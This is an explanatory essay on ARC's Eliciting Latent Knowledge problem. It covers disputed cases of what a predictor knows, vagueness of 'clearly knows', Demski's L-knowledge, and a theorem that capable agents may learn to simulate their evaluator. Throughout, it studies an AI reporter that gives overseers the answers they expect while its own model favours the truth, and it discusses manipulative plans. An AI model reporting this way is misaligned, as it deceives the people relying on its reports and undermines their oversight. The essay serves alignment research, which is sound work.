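| Thief | Plans that protect the diamond | Disputed plans | Chance that the search picks a disputed plan |
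|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| Capable | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 50% |
| Very capable | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The reporter is equally honest in all three rows, but a better thief leaves fewer plans that work, so the disputed plans make up a larger share of those that pass.

When Christiano and colleagues discuss how to use honest answers, they assume that it is relatively easy to keep people safe while an AI pursues complex plans. If so, the first row is the realistic one. But they also want the AI to protect people from opponents as sophisticated as itself, and those opponents could create the situation in the last row. A thief who had studied the predictor could also choose robberies that it understands only doubtfully. The AI would still be negligent, but such cases would no longer be rare, because the thief would be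 searching for them.

The owner could respond by accepting a plan only if the predictor plainly knows that everyone is safe. The shelter plan would fail this test, since the predictor never worked out that the residents would survive. But the test requires an honest answer about what the predictor knows, which is the thing in dispute. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid such questions, so they chose ones about objective facts in the outside world.

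A builder might do better to design a reporter that reveals more than the game requires. Demski sees no danger in a reporter that knows too much, because the safety problem comes only from facts that the predictor has and the humans lack. A reporter that completed the predictor's missing step would report that the residents were dead, and nobody would have to decide whether the predictor had known. Completing the step takes little computation in Fragments but not in Shortcut, so this approach isn't always practical.

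### Harms that narrow elicitation misses

Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation will miss some harms even when the predictor knows about them. For example, they don't expect a reporter to flag tiny machines in Bob's brain that make him say "7", although machines in people's brains are clearly abnormal. Humans already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as noise, and the AI may treat the machines as part of that noise.

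This becomes dangerous if someone chooses the noise. In another of their examples, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. The viewer notices nothing odd, but five years later decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Narrow elicitation can show whether the people on camera are really alive, but it can't distinguish random events from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

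The argument from safety is vulnerable to this problem because it relies on people growing wiser. Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure in which a person chooses which of their possible selves tomorrow to trust. The person uses the AI's honest answers to check, for instance, that this future self has eaten and is unhurt. That self then chooses the next one, and so on, until a much wiser successor judges what the AI should do. The viewer of the advertisement would pass every one of these daily checks.

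A more ambitious reporter might warn people that something was manipulating them, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the approaches in their report could produce one. They propose to rely instead on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer doesn't much care which one they see, so the AI can consider many versions of the viewer, each of whom saw a different one. If 999 out of 1,000 versions dislike a world full of paperclips and one loves it, the average verdict is against paperclips. This method doesn't require anyone to know how the advertisement influenced the viewer, or even that it did.

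Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the average can mislead. Suppose people stay sane only in air close to the Earth's, and slowly lose their minds in most other atmospheres. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would side with the people who had gone mad. In such cases, they would let a situation's resemblance to the conditions humans are adapted to override the average. They would not simply trust whatever happens by default, because the default may include someone else's manipulation. The AI would also have to work out what would have happened if an attacker had acted differently, which is the harder kind of counterfactual. They call the whole idea their best guess and say it needs much more work.

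Averaging over many versions of the owner doesn't help in the shelter example, because they all get their facts from the same reporter. If the reporter wrongly answers that the residents are alive, every version will believe it.

### Whether it is clear which cases are clear

To count only the clear cases, the players must know which cases are clear. A series of predictors like Fragments could each need slightly more computation than the last for the missing step. At some point in the series, people may agree that a predictor probably knows but disagree about whether it *clearly* knows.

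Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates it with twilight, which lies on the border between day and night. People can't say exactly when twilight begins, so twilight has borderline cases of its own.

Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, considers the claim that nothing in such a row is definitely one thing while its neighbour is definitely the opposite. This claim fits a gradual change, and no paradox follows from it. But Wright adds that if the line between definite and borderline cases is also vague, there is a case for saying that the word "definitely" only postpones the problem.

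Adding more categories doesn't help, because new verdicts for the cases in between give judges more boundaries to argue about. *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (Bobzien, 2013) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Mark Sainsbury describes a hierarchy where a word that is vague to order *n* has 2ⁿ boundaries and so sorts things into 2ⁿ + 1 groups. At the first order there are two boundaries and three groups, which for the ELK game are "knows", "doesn't know" and "undetermined". At the second there are four boundaries and five groups, and at the tenth there are 1,024 boundaries.

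Some philosophers doubt that the hierarchy exists. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, grants that people could not make a vague word precise by stipulating a new term for its borderline cases, but questions whether this commits anyone to an endless series of borderline kinds. *How vagueness could cut out at any order* argues that vagueness could stop at some level. Nobody has shown that it stops at the first level for "knows", but if it did, there would be an exact set of clear cases and the lenient rule would always give a result.

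#### Two kinds of clarity

Let *K* mean that the predictor knows better than the reporter's wrong answer, and let C*K* mean that *K* is clearly true. The case is borderline when neither C*K* nor C¬*K* holds, where ¬ means "not". Under the lenient rule, the wrong answer defeats the builder only if C*K* holds, so it matters for the game whether C*K* can hold when people can't tell that it does.

In *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it*, Bobzien distinguishes two notions of clarity that give different answers when it is unclear whether a case is clear. Such a case can't be clear in the *self-revealing* sense, but it may be clear in the *concealable* sense, just as someone may be in the bedroom even when it is unclear whether she is there or in the bathroom.

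Self-revealing clarity suits the game better. Under it, judges who have good reason to doubt that a counterexample is clear can rule that it isn't, and the builder doesn't lose to it. Under concealable clarity, a builder might have lost without anyone being able to establish it.

However, self-revealing clarity puts the builder at a disadvantage, at least on the theory Bobzien calls columnar higher-order vagueness. On this theory, whatever is clear is clearly clear, and so on without end, but no borderline case is clearly borderline. The breaker's clear wins are therefore secure. The builder is clearly safe only if it is clear that the predictor's knowledge is not clear, which is C¬C*K*. By Bobzien's equivalences, C¬C*K* holds in exactly the same cases as C¬*K*, where the predictor clearly doesn't know. A builder who wants a clear win under the lenient rule must therefore meet the standard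 of the strict rule.

This result depends on the columnar theory, which is contested. The thesis *Higher Order Vagueness* argues that the theory is neither plausible nor consistent. On Sainsbury's hierarchy, by contrast, some cases are clearly borderline, so a builder can clearly survive those cases.

#### How much of the original problem returns

Courts face the same difficulty and still decide cases. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that the vagueness of "clear case" is an insurmountable objection to several popular accounts on which judges give effect to what the law already requires. Endicott concludes that the law sometimes leaves a dispute unresolved, and that judges then have a separate duty to resolve it.

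Precise wording makes such disputes rarer but doesn't end them. Endicott discusses an Ontario regulation that let people in certain places take a bullfrog only if its tibia, a leg bone, was at least five centimetres long. He asks what happens if the bone is curved, and measures four centimetres beside a ruler but six with a tape. If the ELK players agreed that a predictor knows whatever it could work out with a hundredth of a forecast's computation, they might have to decide whether to count operations or elapsed time. A calculation that many processors could share might meet a limit on time but exceed one on operations. An agreed limit would still be worth having, because it would leave far fewer disputes.

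The players could also avoid drawing a single line between clear and unclear cases. *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity* (2010) proposes treating clarity as a matter of degree. Researchers could then report how clear a strategy's clearest known failure is, instead of only whether the strategy won. Someone would still have to choose a cut-off before relying on the strategy, but they could base it on how much harm a failure might do.

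Unlike a court, which has to take the dispute that arrives, a breaker in the ELK game can look for a clearer case. If the players can't agree that a failure is clear, the breaker can change the predictor so that no step is missing, and try the strategy again. If the strategy still fails, the players don't need to settle the earlier case. The vagueness of "clear" therefore affects the result only when a strategy succeeds in every case that all the players accept as clear and fails in some that they don't.

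## Formal definitions of knowledge and what has been proved with them

If a definition of "know" settled what every predictor knows, there would be no disputed cases, and the argument that the game is ill-posed would lose its second premise. Demski proposed several definitions in his post on levels of knowledge, but for a different reason. He understood Christiano and colleagues to want a strategy that works even when the correct translation into human terms is arbitrarily complex. No training procedure could find such a translation, so he looked for a definition of knowledge that would limit how much an honest reporter has to work out.

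Christiano replied that even a very complex translator might require little training beyond what the predictor already needs. But whether that is true also depends on what counts as knowledge, because a reporter has more to translate under a generous definition than under a strict one.

### Everything that follows from the predictor's state

Demski numbered his three levels by how much they require of a reporter. At the third and most demanding level, the predictor knows whatever anyone could infer from its internal computation, given unlimited time. To make this exact, he imagined an outside observer with a probability distribution over both the world and the predictor. The observer updates on a complete record of the predictor's computation, called an execution trace. The correct answer to a question is whatever the observer then believes.

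At this level, all of the invented predictors count as knowing that the diamond has left the room, because there is no limit on the observer's computation. Even Ciphertext, which has an encrypted record of the theft but no key, counts, since the observer can try every key.

The amount of computation therefore no longer produces borderline cases, but the choice of observer does. Suppose some pattern in the trace occurs in 90% of the runs with a theft and in 1% of the runs without one. After seeing the pattern, an observer who expected thefts in 1% of runs will put the chance of a theft at 48%, while one who expected them in 10% of runs will put it at 91%. To get a verdict, the players would have to agree on an observer and on how probable a fact must be before the predictor counts as knowing it.

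In an earlier essay, Demski gave another reason why choosing the observer is hard. A predictor may describe the world in concepts that no human has. The observer can work out what those concepts imply about diamonds only if the distribution already connects them to diamonds. So anyone who chooses a suitable observer has already solved a translation problem.

Demski also considered using the probabilities that people would reach if they could study the predictor for as long as they liked, though he admitted that this was a bit absurd as a method. If some other reporter did better, and a good argument showed that it did, these people would eventually find the argument and adopt that reporter's answers. A counterexample would therefore need a predictor that knows something even though no argument could show that its internal state tracks the truth. Demski thought any such case would be philosophically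 borderline. If he was right, there would be no clear counterexample to a strategy that matched these people's probabilities.

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to define tracking the truth. On his definition, people know something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Tracker, the predictor that follows the diamond down the chute, may fail this test even though it seems to be a plain case of knowledge. If someone had secretly blocked the chute, the diamond would have stayed in the building, but Tracker would still have predicted that it was outside.

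Demski noticed the same difficulty with a line of dominoes and replaced Nozick's "would" with a conditional probability. The test is then how often the diamond is gone when the predictor's state indicates that it is gone. Blocked chutes are rare, so Tracker passes. But the result depends on which situations the players include. A human simulator's answers match the facts perfectly in training and stop matching them when a thief fools the camera. Demski warned that a high correlation in training might not last once the system is in use.

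A commenter on the essay suggested measuring knowledge by what it lets an agent achieve. If Alice were given Bob's preferences and satisfied them better than Bob does with the same resources, she must know something he doesn't. Demski replied that this assumes we can replace Alice's goals without changing her beliefs. For a predictor whose computation nobody understands, separating goals from beliefs is probably at least as hard as finding out what it knows.

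### Knowledge as cheap access

Demski's second level excludes facts that take too much work to extract. At this level, a predictor knows a fact if a computationally close version of the predictor could report it. He provisionally formalizes this as *L-knowledge*.

The definition concerns a fact *X*, which is either true or false, and a program for reading the predictor. The program takes the execution trace as its input and gives two outputs, each of them yes or no. The first output indicates whether the program can decide *X* in this situation. If it can, the second indicates whether *X* is true. Let *K* be the length of the program in bits and *T* the number of steps it takes to run. The predictor has L-knowledge of *X* in a situation if there is a program whose first output there is "yes" and for which

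*K* + log₂ *T* < *L*.

The number *L* limits the sum of a program's length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so one extra bit of length counts as much as doubling the running time. A program of 400 bits that runs for 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) has a total of 400 + 30 = 430. If no program has a lower total, the predictor knows the fact at *L* = 500 but not at *L* = 420.

The first output allows a program to abstain. Without it, a program would have to be right about *X* in every situation, including those in which the predictor has no knowledge of it. Demski couldn't require only that the program be right in the situation at hand, because either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" would meet that requirement, and both are very short.

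We can try the definition on the invented predictors. One of them, the scrambled version of Ciphertext, contains the key and uses it to make forecasts, but nobody can extract the key from it. Suppose that a forecast takes 2⁴⁰ steps and that the fastest programs for reading off whether the diamond has left the room are as follows.

| Predictor | What the program does | *K* | *T* | *K* + log₂ *T* | Does the forecast use the fact? |
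|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Looks up the diamond's position | 300 | 2²⁰ | 320 | Yes |
| Fragments | Completes the one missing step | 400 | 2³⁰ | 430 | No |
| Shortcut | Simulates the whole theft | 400 | 2⁷⁰ | 470 | No |
| Ciphertext | Tries every key | 400 | 2²⁶⁶ | 666 | No |
| Ciphertext, scrambled | Tries every key | 400 | 2²⁶⁶ | 666 | Yes |

At *L* = 420, only Tracker counts as knowing that the diamond has gone. At 450 Fragments does too, and at 500 so does Shortcut, although the simulation takes a billion times as much computation as the forecast. Because time is measured by its logarithm, a billionfold increase adds only 30 bits, about as much as four characters of program text. At 700 even Ciphertext counts as knowing, so the definition excludes Demski's encrypted book only if *L* is low enough.

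The dispute about Fragments is now about the value of *L*. A builder whose reporter gives the wrong answer with Fragments will argue for 420, and the breaker will argue for 500. The ordinary meaning of "know" doesn't favour either number. Narrowing the dispute to one number is still progress, because whoever chooses it to win this case must accept its consequences in all the others.

They would also have to agree on the formula, since any formula that rises with both length and time would express the same idea. If they added ten times the logarithm instead, Fragments would score 700 and Shortcut 1,100, so a limit that separates the two would be much easier to find. A program's length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, but a few hundred bits would be enough to reverse most of the verdicts above.

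*Implications of automated ontology identification* covers only predictors whose intermediate results are close enough to the answer, but it leaves this closeness vague. L-knowledge offers one possible way to measure it, *K* + log₂ *T*.

### Demski's objections to his own definition

Demski suspected that L-knowledge was still too easy to achieve, because a program can abstain in every situation except one and have the right answer for that one hard-coded. Suppose 900 bits and 2²⁰ steps are enough to recognise the trace from the night of the theft. Such a program has a complexity of about 920 (its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time). At *L* = 1,000 the predictor therefore counts as knowing whether the thief has a sister, even if nothing in its data bears on the thief's family. To avoid this, *L* has to stay below the complexity of recognising a single situation,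 which differs from one situation to the next.

This also undermines a natural way of choosing *L*. Since Christiano hoped that a reporter need not be much more complex than the predictor, the players might let *L* grow with the predictor's size. But describing a large model takes billions of bits, and recognising one particular night at the SmartVault takes far fewer, so every fact would count as known.

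A researcher who built on Demski's work required the program to answer correctly in all situations, and considered only questions that have an answer. This requirement excludes programs that just recognise one night. However, a predictor that understands thefts through the chute but not through a tunnel would count as knowing about neither, because the program would have to be right about both.

Demski's definition is also too strict. The program must be right whenever it gives an answer, so a program that is right 95% of the time does not show that the predictor knows anything. He mentioned a relaxed version that tolerates some errors but didn't develop it. A simple relaxation would fail where thefts are rare. If the diamond is safe on 99 nights out of 100, a program that always answers "it is in the room" is right 99% of the time. The predictor would then count as knowing that the diamond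 was in the room on the night it disappeared.

Finally, L-knowledge requires only that a suitable program exists. Demski pointed out that the right translation might be quick to run but intractable to find. In Scrambled Ciphertext, for example, a program could contain the 256-bit key instead of searching for it. This would increase its length to 656 bits and cut its running time to perhaps 2²⁰ steps, for a total of 676, almost the same as before. The program would run in a moment, but nobody could write it without the key.

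### Knowing that it knows

Demski's first level, the strictest, also requires a predictor to know that it has the knowledge. The believer in water-demons does not know this. Demski had deception in mind, arguing that a system can deceive someone only if it knows that a computationally close version of itself could tell the truth. People might therefore be able to eliminate deception without solving the harder versions of ELK.

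He also hoped that this level would limit the computation needed to find the correct translation as well as to run it. Presumably a predictor that knew what it knew would contain some information about where to find the translation. But he had no idea how to formalise the level and did not pursue it further.

Even an exact version would be a poor fit for the game. Tracker has variables for the diamond, the arm and the chute, but it may have none for its own computation. Without those, it would not know at the first level that the diamond had gone. The same is true of the original example of the swapped diamond, so the breaker would lose a case that everyone now treats as clear. A human simulator can mislead the owner without any part of the system representing that it is doing so.

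### Definitions that count too much or too little

Demski sees no danger in a reporter that knows too much, so he also thinks it is safe for a definition to count too much as knowledge. A builder who could elicit all L-knowledge would therefore not need to find the exact boundary of knowledge, as long as L-knowledge includes everything the predictor really knows.

The third level seems to satisfy that condition, because whatever a predictor knows ought to follow from its state. Demski found it much less obvious that L-knowledge does. If *L* is too low, the predictor may know facts that the definition leaves out, and a reporter could be wrong about those facts without breaking any rule.

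A broad definition of knowledge is safe for the owner but may be impossible for the builder to satisfy. At the third level, an honest reporter has to break Ciphertext's encryption. Demski took this excessive demand as a sign that nobody needs to solve such a hard version of the problem.

Christiano's account, on which a model knows only what it uses, is more likely to count too little as knowledge. A critic objected that nothing behind a screen covering the camera affects the footage, so a predictor that has worked out the screen is there has no use for what happens behind it. On Christiano's account, the predictor would then know nothing about what happens there, which is what the owner wants to know. The owner could then only protect themselves by asking about the screen instead.

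#### From using a fact to being able to report it

Christiano thought his account was strictly narrower than Demski's second level. Fragments shows one half of this claim, because it can obtain the fact with little computation but doesn't use it. The other half, that a model can obtain whatever it uses with little computation, is close to a conjecture Demski made about planning.

Demski calls the ability to make plans that rely on a fact *planning-knowledge*. He conjectured that planning-knowledge of a fact implies L-knowledge of it for some fairly low *L*. If he is right, a reporter that revealed all L-knowledge would protect the owner against malign use of hidden facts.

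This is plausible. If the SmartVault locks the east door when the thief is in the east wing and the west door otherwise, a program can locate the thief by checking which door is locked. But most plans depend on many facts at once, so a program might need a long list of which actions go with which facts, and long programs are penalized.

Scrambled Ciphertext is a possible counterexample. By the figures above, the conjecture fails for this predictor at *L* = 500 and holds at *L* = 700. Even at 700, the conjecture offers the owner little protection, because the program that would reveal the theft exists but nobody can find it. A version that protected the owner would also have to limit the computation needed to find the program.

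### Belief and honesty in a causal model

Demski's main claim about L-knowledge remains a conjecture. Friedl and colleagues prove theorems, but they start from a definition of belief rather than knowledge. They represent an agent's beliefs as a model of how the world works, and take no side in the philosophical dispute over whether beliefs are internal representations or are defined by behaviour.

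Their models are causal influence diagrams, Bayes nets in which some variables stand for the agent's decisions and others for its reward. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements but isn't in the report, and the developers can't see it either. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but their reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

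An agent in this framework is a rule that gives a way of answering for every possible change in the environment, such as a move to a hotter country or a wind gauge that jams and always shows "no wind". The agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change. When the gauge jams, a robustly capable agent rewarded for being right about the actual weather will ignore the reading and infer the wind from the other measurements.

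Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true model of the environment from the agent's subjective model. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's subjective model makes most probable. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 answers honestly when it says "sunshine", even if it is raining.

If linesmen are right 99% of the time, a football referee who relies on them will sometimes make an honest but false call. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and rejects a correct report. This referee is also honest, but the mistake comes from a bad model of the world rather than a lack of information.

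Friedl and colleagues' definition resembles Demski's third level. Demski conditions an outside observer's probabilities on the predictor's computation, while Friedl and colleagues condition the agent's own probabilities on its observations. Both definitions ignore the computation that inference requires. Under either one, Fragments would already have completed its missing step, so there could be no question of whether it knows.

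#### When truthful answers are also honest

Rewarding true answers gives an agent a reason to be honest. Suppose a perfect video review checks every call and rewards the referee for each correct one. A referee who trusts the linesmen expects to be right 99% of the time by following them and 1% of the time by contradicting them, so the referee does best by reporting their own belief. Random errors in the review needn't change this. For example, if the review reverses one verdict in ten, following the linesmen still earns the reward 89.2% of the time.

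Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful policies are the same for a sufficiently capable agent, as long as its observations are enough to determine the answer. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent's *regret*, the expected reward it loses by acting less than optimally. If the regret is at most δ under every change in the environment, the probabilities in the agent's model differ from the true ones by at most *c*δ, for some constant *c*. When the observations determine the answer, its true probability is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − *c*δ and gives any other answer at most *c*δ. For example, if *c* is 4 and δ is 0.1, the correct answer gets at least 0.6 and any other gets at most 0.4, so the agent's best guess is correct.

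This result also bears on whether knowledge is determinate. Under its conditions, an agent's performance across enough changes determines what its model of the world must be like, however strange its internal workings. Shortcut would presumably not meet those conditions, because a rule that leads straight from commands to pictures would contain nothing to adjust if someone bricked up the chute.

However, few real systems will come close to the best possible performance under every change, and the breaker in the ELK game can choose a predictor that doesn't. The result also holds only for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, where the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's decision affects nothing except its reward. A reporter that only answers questions might meet the last condition, but a SmartVault that moves its own actuators does not.

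### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues model human feedback by adding an evaluator that rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives this guess is an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

They prove that every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the fact differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a diamond has gone, and also 95% sure that the evaluator, looking at a picture on a screen, will judge it to be there. Answering "it is there" earns the reward 95% of the time, and answering "it has gone" earns it only 5% of the time.

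The impossibility theorem covers the more hopeful situation in which the evaluator is always right during training. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes at least one in some situation outside it.
2. An agent could have the goal of giving the most probable answer or the goal of matching the evaluator. In training, the same policies are best for both.
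3. Consider an agent that has a correct model of the world and tries to match the evaluator everywhere. It performs perfectly in training.
4. As far as the developers know, their training strategy could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. It could therefore produce this one.
5. Outside training, this agent repeats the evaluator's mistake although its own model favours the true answer.

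In one example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty. The trained agent may have learned either to detect faults or to predict the engineer's labels. Nobody can tell which until the agent is given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This is the breaker's argument against the baseline strategy, but it no longer depends on how the predictor reasons or on whether the evaluator is human.

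The result depends most on the fourth step. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy with this property *indifferent* between the agents it might produce. In their abstract, they apply the result to strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour, but behavioural feedback does not by itself make a strategy indifferent. A training procedure might favour simpler agents among those that earn the same reward, and the honest agent might be simpler. If a builder could prove this about a particular procedure, the theorem would not apply to it.

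#### Access to the model's internals

ARC's reporter reads the predictor's internal computation, but the failure of the baseline strategy shows that this alone doesn't get around the theorem. The training procedure also has to treat the direct translator and the human simulator differently.

Some of ARC's strategies attempt this, for example by penalizing slow reporters, which makes the penalty depend on how a reporter computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues thought that such penalties gave direct translation a meaningful advantage, although the penalties did not solve the problem. The theorem doesn't apply to a strategy whose penalty rules out the human simulator.

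The framework couldn't easily describe such a penalty because it treats an agent only as a rule for choosing policies. Two networks that always behave alike therefore count as the same agent, even if they work differently inside. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from interpretability methods in future work. Despite the paper's title, the theorem leaves open whether a strategy that inspects the model could solve ELK.

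### Murky cases and impossibility arguments

Christiano remarked that arguments for the impossibility of ELK very often involve murky cases. The 2026 theorem is a good test of this remark because it is an impossibility argument with every assumption written down.

The agent's belief is clear in the proof. In the third step, the agent has a correct model of the world, including the situation in which the evaluator goes wrong. According to its model, the true answer is the most probable, but the agent gives a different one.

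The definition of honesty draws a sharper line than ARC would. If an agent gives "the diamond has gone" a probability of 0.51 and "it is there" 0.49, then answering "it is there" counts as dishonest, though ARC would hardly say that the agent unambiguously knew better. The proof compares goals using a reward of 1 for the most probable answer and 0 for any other, so even this case counts as a large failure. An evaluator that made mistakes only on such finely balanced questions would satisfy the theorem's conditions. But the proof doesn't need these doubtful cases, because it works equally well if the agent is 99% sure that a thief has swapped the diamond.

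The beliefs in the proof are clear partly because of two assumptions Friedl and colleagues make. Assuming shared variables rules out alien predictors, and assuming perfect reasoning rules out Fragments. The proof shows that a strategy can be inadequate without relying on any indefinite beliefs, though it doesn't show that real predictors have definite ones.

Christiano's remark still applies to a stronger kind of argument, a proof that *no* strategy can succeed. Such a proof would need a predictor that defeats every feasible training procedure, including those that inspect its internals. Scrambled programs are natural candidates because they are hard to inspect, but what they know is disputed. If the breaker uses a more readable predictor instead, its knowledge becomes clear, but the builder may also gain a way to extract it. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues wrote that if ELK had a fundamental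 difficulty, nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured it. The new theorem doesn't supply one, because it doesn't cover the strategies they considered most promising.

### Explanation in place of knowledge

ARC has tried to use a model's internals without defining knowledge. Its post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out a plan to make the idea of an explanation exact, using what ARC calls probabilistic heuristic arguments, then find sufficiently specific explanations for a model's important behaviour, and finally check whether a particular instance of that behaviour happens because of a given explanation. The author had some intuition for why the first and last steps should be possible, but no simple story for why anyone should be able to find the explanations, and regarded finding them as the main technical risk.

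The Alignment Research Center's proposal to ask only whether a diamond appears on camera for the normal reason would make some disputed cases easier. Fragments predicts that the camera will show a sparkling stone because it has inferred that the arm put one on the pedestal. That is clearly not the normal reason, so the owner can reject the plan without anyone having to decide whether Fragments knew that the diamond had left the room.

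Shortcut remains difficult because its computation may be the same for the diamond and the copy, in which case a check would have no difference to detect. The Alignment Research Center's example of the Fermat test raises much the same problem.

ARC's later formal results concern a simpler problem: estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the mean, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. ARC describes an algorithm that reads the network's weights instead and reaches a given accuracy, averaged over networks with different weights, with less computation. This shows that reading a network's weights can be more efficient than watching its behaviour, but estimating an average over random inputs is still far from determining why one forecast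 shows a diamond.

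## What a worst-case solution could claim

A builder who says that a strategy solves ELK in the worst case could mean only that nobody has found a clear counterexample. The builder could also mean that the strategy provably works under one definition of knowledge, or that it provably works under every acceptable definition. Disputed cases affect each claim differently.

### A failed search and two kinds of theorem

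Christiano and colleagues say their ultimate goal is a strategy for which they "can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard". Failing to find a counterexample can be good evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof, and it can mislead. For example, SIKE, a proposed encryption scheme that grew out of an idea from 2011, survived years of public scrutiny. In 2022 two researchers found an attack that broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core.

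A theorem would exclude that kind of surprise if the proof is correct and real training fits its assumptions. But a theorem about knowledge needs a definition of knowledge, and it guarantees nothing about cases the definition leaves out. Under Demski's L-knowledge, a predictor knows a fact if a sufficiently short and fast program could read the fact off the predictor. Fragments, the invented predictor that stopped one step short of working out where the diamond was, doesn't count as knowing if the limit is 420. A critic could accept a proof that used this limit and still object that Fragments knew the diamond was gone and the reporter said it was there.

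The most ambitious claim would cover every definition that this critic could reasonably prefer. Philosophers of vagueness call such definitions *admissible precisifications*. A precisification makes a vague word exact, and it is admissible if it respects how people already use the word. For men, "tall" could start at 183 centimetres or at 186, but not at 150. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification. So it is true that a man of 210 centimetres is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 184 is.

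ARC's publications don't use this idea, and its application to ELK here is new. An admissible definition of "know" has to count Tracker, which follows the diamond down the chute, as knowing that the diamond is gone. It also has to count Ciphertext, which has an encrypted record of the theft but no key, as not knowing. It can count Fragments as either. It should also treat similar cases consistently. If a predictor counts as knowing a fact that it could work out in a thousand steps, an otherwise identical predictor that needs only a hundred must count as knowing it too.

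Let *F* be the set of cases in which the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and let *K*(*d*) be the set in which the predictor knows better under definition *d*. A theorem under *d* is that *F* and *K*(*d*) share no cases. The stronger theorem is that this holds for every admissible *d*, or equivalently that *F* shares no cases with the union of all the sets *K*(*d*). Under the lenient rule, where a disputed case never defeats the builder, the guarantee is only that *F* shares no cases with the intersection of these sets, which contains the cases that count as knowledge under every admissible definition.

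A builder could prove the stronger theorem in one step by using a definition broad enough to include all the admissible ones, even if that broad definition isn't itself admissible. But Demski's most generous level is too broad, because it would require the reporter to break Ciphertext's encryption.

Even without such excess, the stronger theorem may be unattainable, because an admissible definition could count the scrambled version of Ciphertext as knowing a fact that nobody can feasibly extract. People may also disagree about which definitions are admissible, so a theorem should list the ones it covers.

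### A thousand tampering plans

Suppose a SmartVault is considering 1,000 plans that all lose the diamond while the footage shows it on its pedestal. The predictor clearly knows about the loss in 700 of them, disputably knows in 200, and clearly doesn't know in 100. One definition of knowledge requires the predictor to use the fact, and it counts the loss as known in 80 of the disputed plans. Another requires the fact to be easy for the predictor to access, and it counts the loss as known in 150. Thirty of the disputed plans satisfy both definitions, so each of the 200 satisfies at least one.

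| Claim | Clearly known (700) | Disputed (200) | Clearly unknown (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found a clear counterexample | Evidence but no guarantee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Theorem under the use definition | All | 80 | None |
| Theorem under the access definition | All | 150 | None |
| Theorem under every admissible definition | All | All | None |

The failed search doesn't guarantee a correct answer even for the clear plans. If the reporter wrongly answered "yes, it is there" for 7 of the 700, and the breakers checked 40 at random, they would miss all seven about two times in three. Good breakers look where they expect a strategy to fail, so their failure to find anything is better evidence than a random check would be, though nobody can say how much better.

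Two separate theorems about two different reporters would help the owner more than either one alone, because the owner could ask both reporters and reject a plan if either answers that the diamond will be gone. Together the theorems would cover all 900 plans about which the predictor knows under at least one definition. No theorem about knowledge helps with the remaining 100, because a reporter that says "yes" there is not hiding anything the predictor knows.

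If someone drew one of the thousand plans at random, the theorem under the use definition would make the owner 78% safe, and the one under every admissible definition 90% safe. But the SmartVault takes the plan with the best score among those that its reporter approves, so the percentages in the table don't give the owner's actual chance of being safe.

Suppose the best plan that protects the diamond scores 95, the 120 disputed plans that the use definition leaves out all score 99, and the 100 unknown plans score 90. If the owner has only the theorem under the use definition, the reporter may approve the 120 disputed plans, and the SmartVault will then lose the diamond every time. With the stronger theorem, it will protect the diamond every time. If the unknown plans score 99 instead, the SmartVault may lose the diamond every time with either theorem. The stronger theorem raises the share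 of plans covered from 78% to 90% in both cases, but it removes the danger only in the first.

### What ARC expects of a solution

Christiano and colleagues hope to find a strategy that appears to work on paper, but they don't promise a theorem. They would then try the strategy on messier predictors that mix many kinds of reasoning, and they expect this step to involve experiments eventually.

A solution must also keep training resources, running time and loss close to the ordinary model's. This rules out some otherwise attractive ideas, such as having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model might need far more resources to train.

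Experimenters can measure training cost, running time and loss, but it is harder to test whether a reporter conceals knowledge. If they staged 1,000 thefts and the reporter missed 30, they wouldn't know whether the predictor knew about those 30. They could train another reporter on the correct answers for similar thefts and see whether it did better. The Alignment Research Center makes a related suggestion, that if training can't find the honest reporter even with correct labels, probably no approach to ELK would work. But even if the new reporter did better, the predictor might not have known about the missed thefts, since the reporter could have worked out the missing facts itself.

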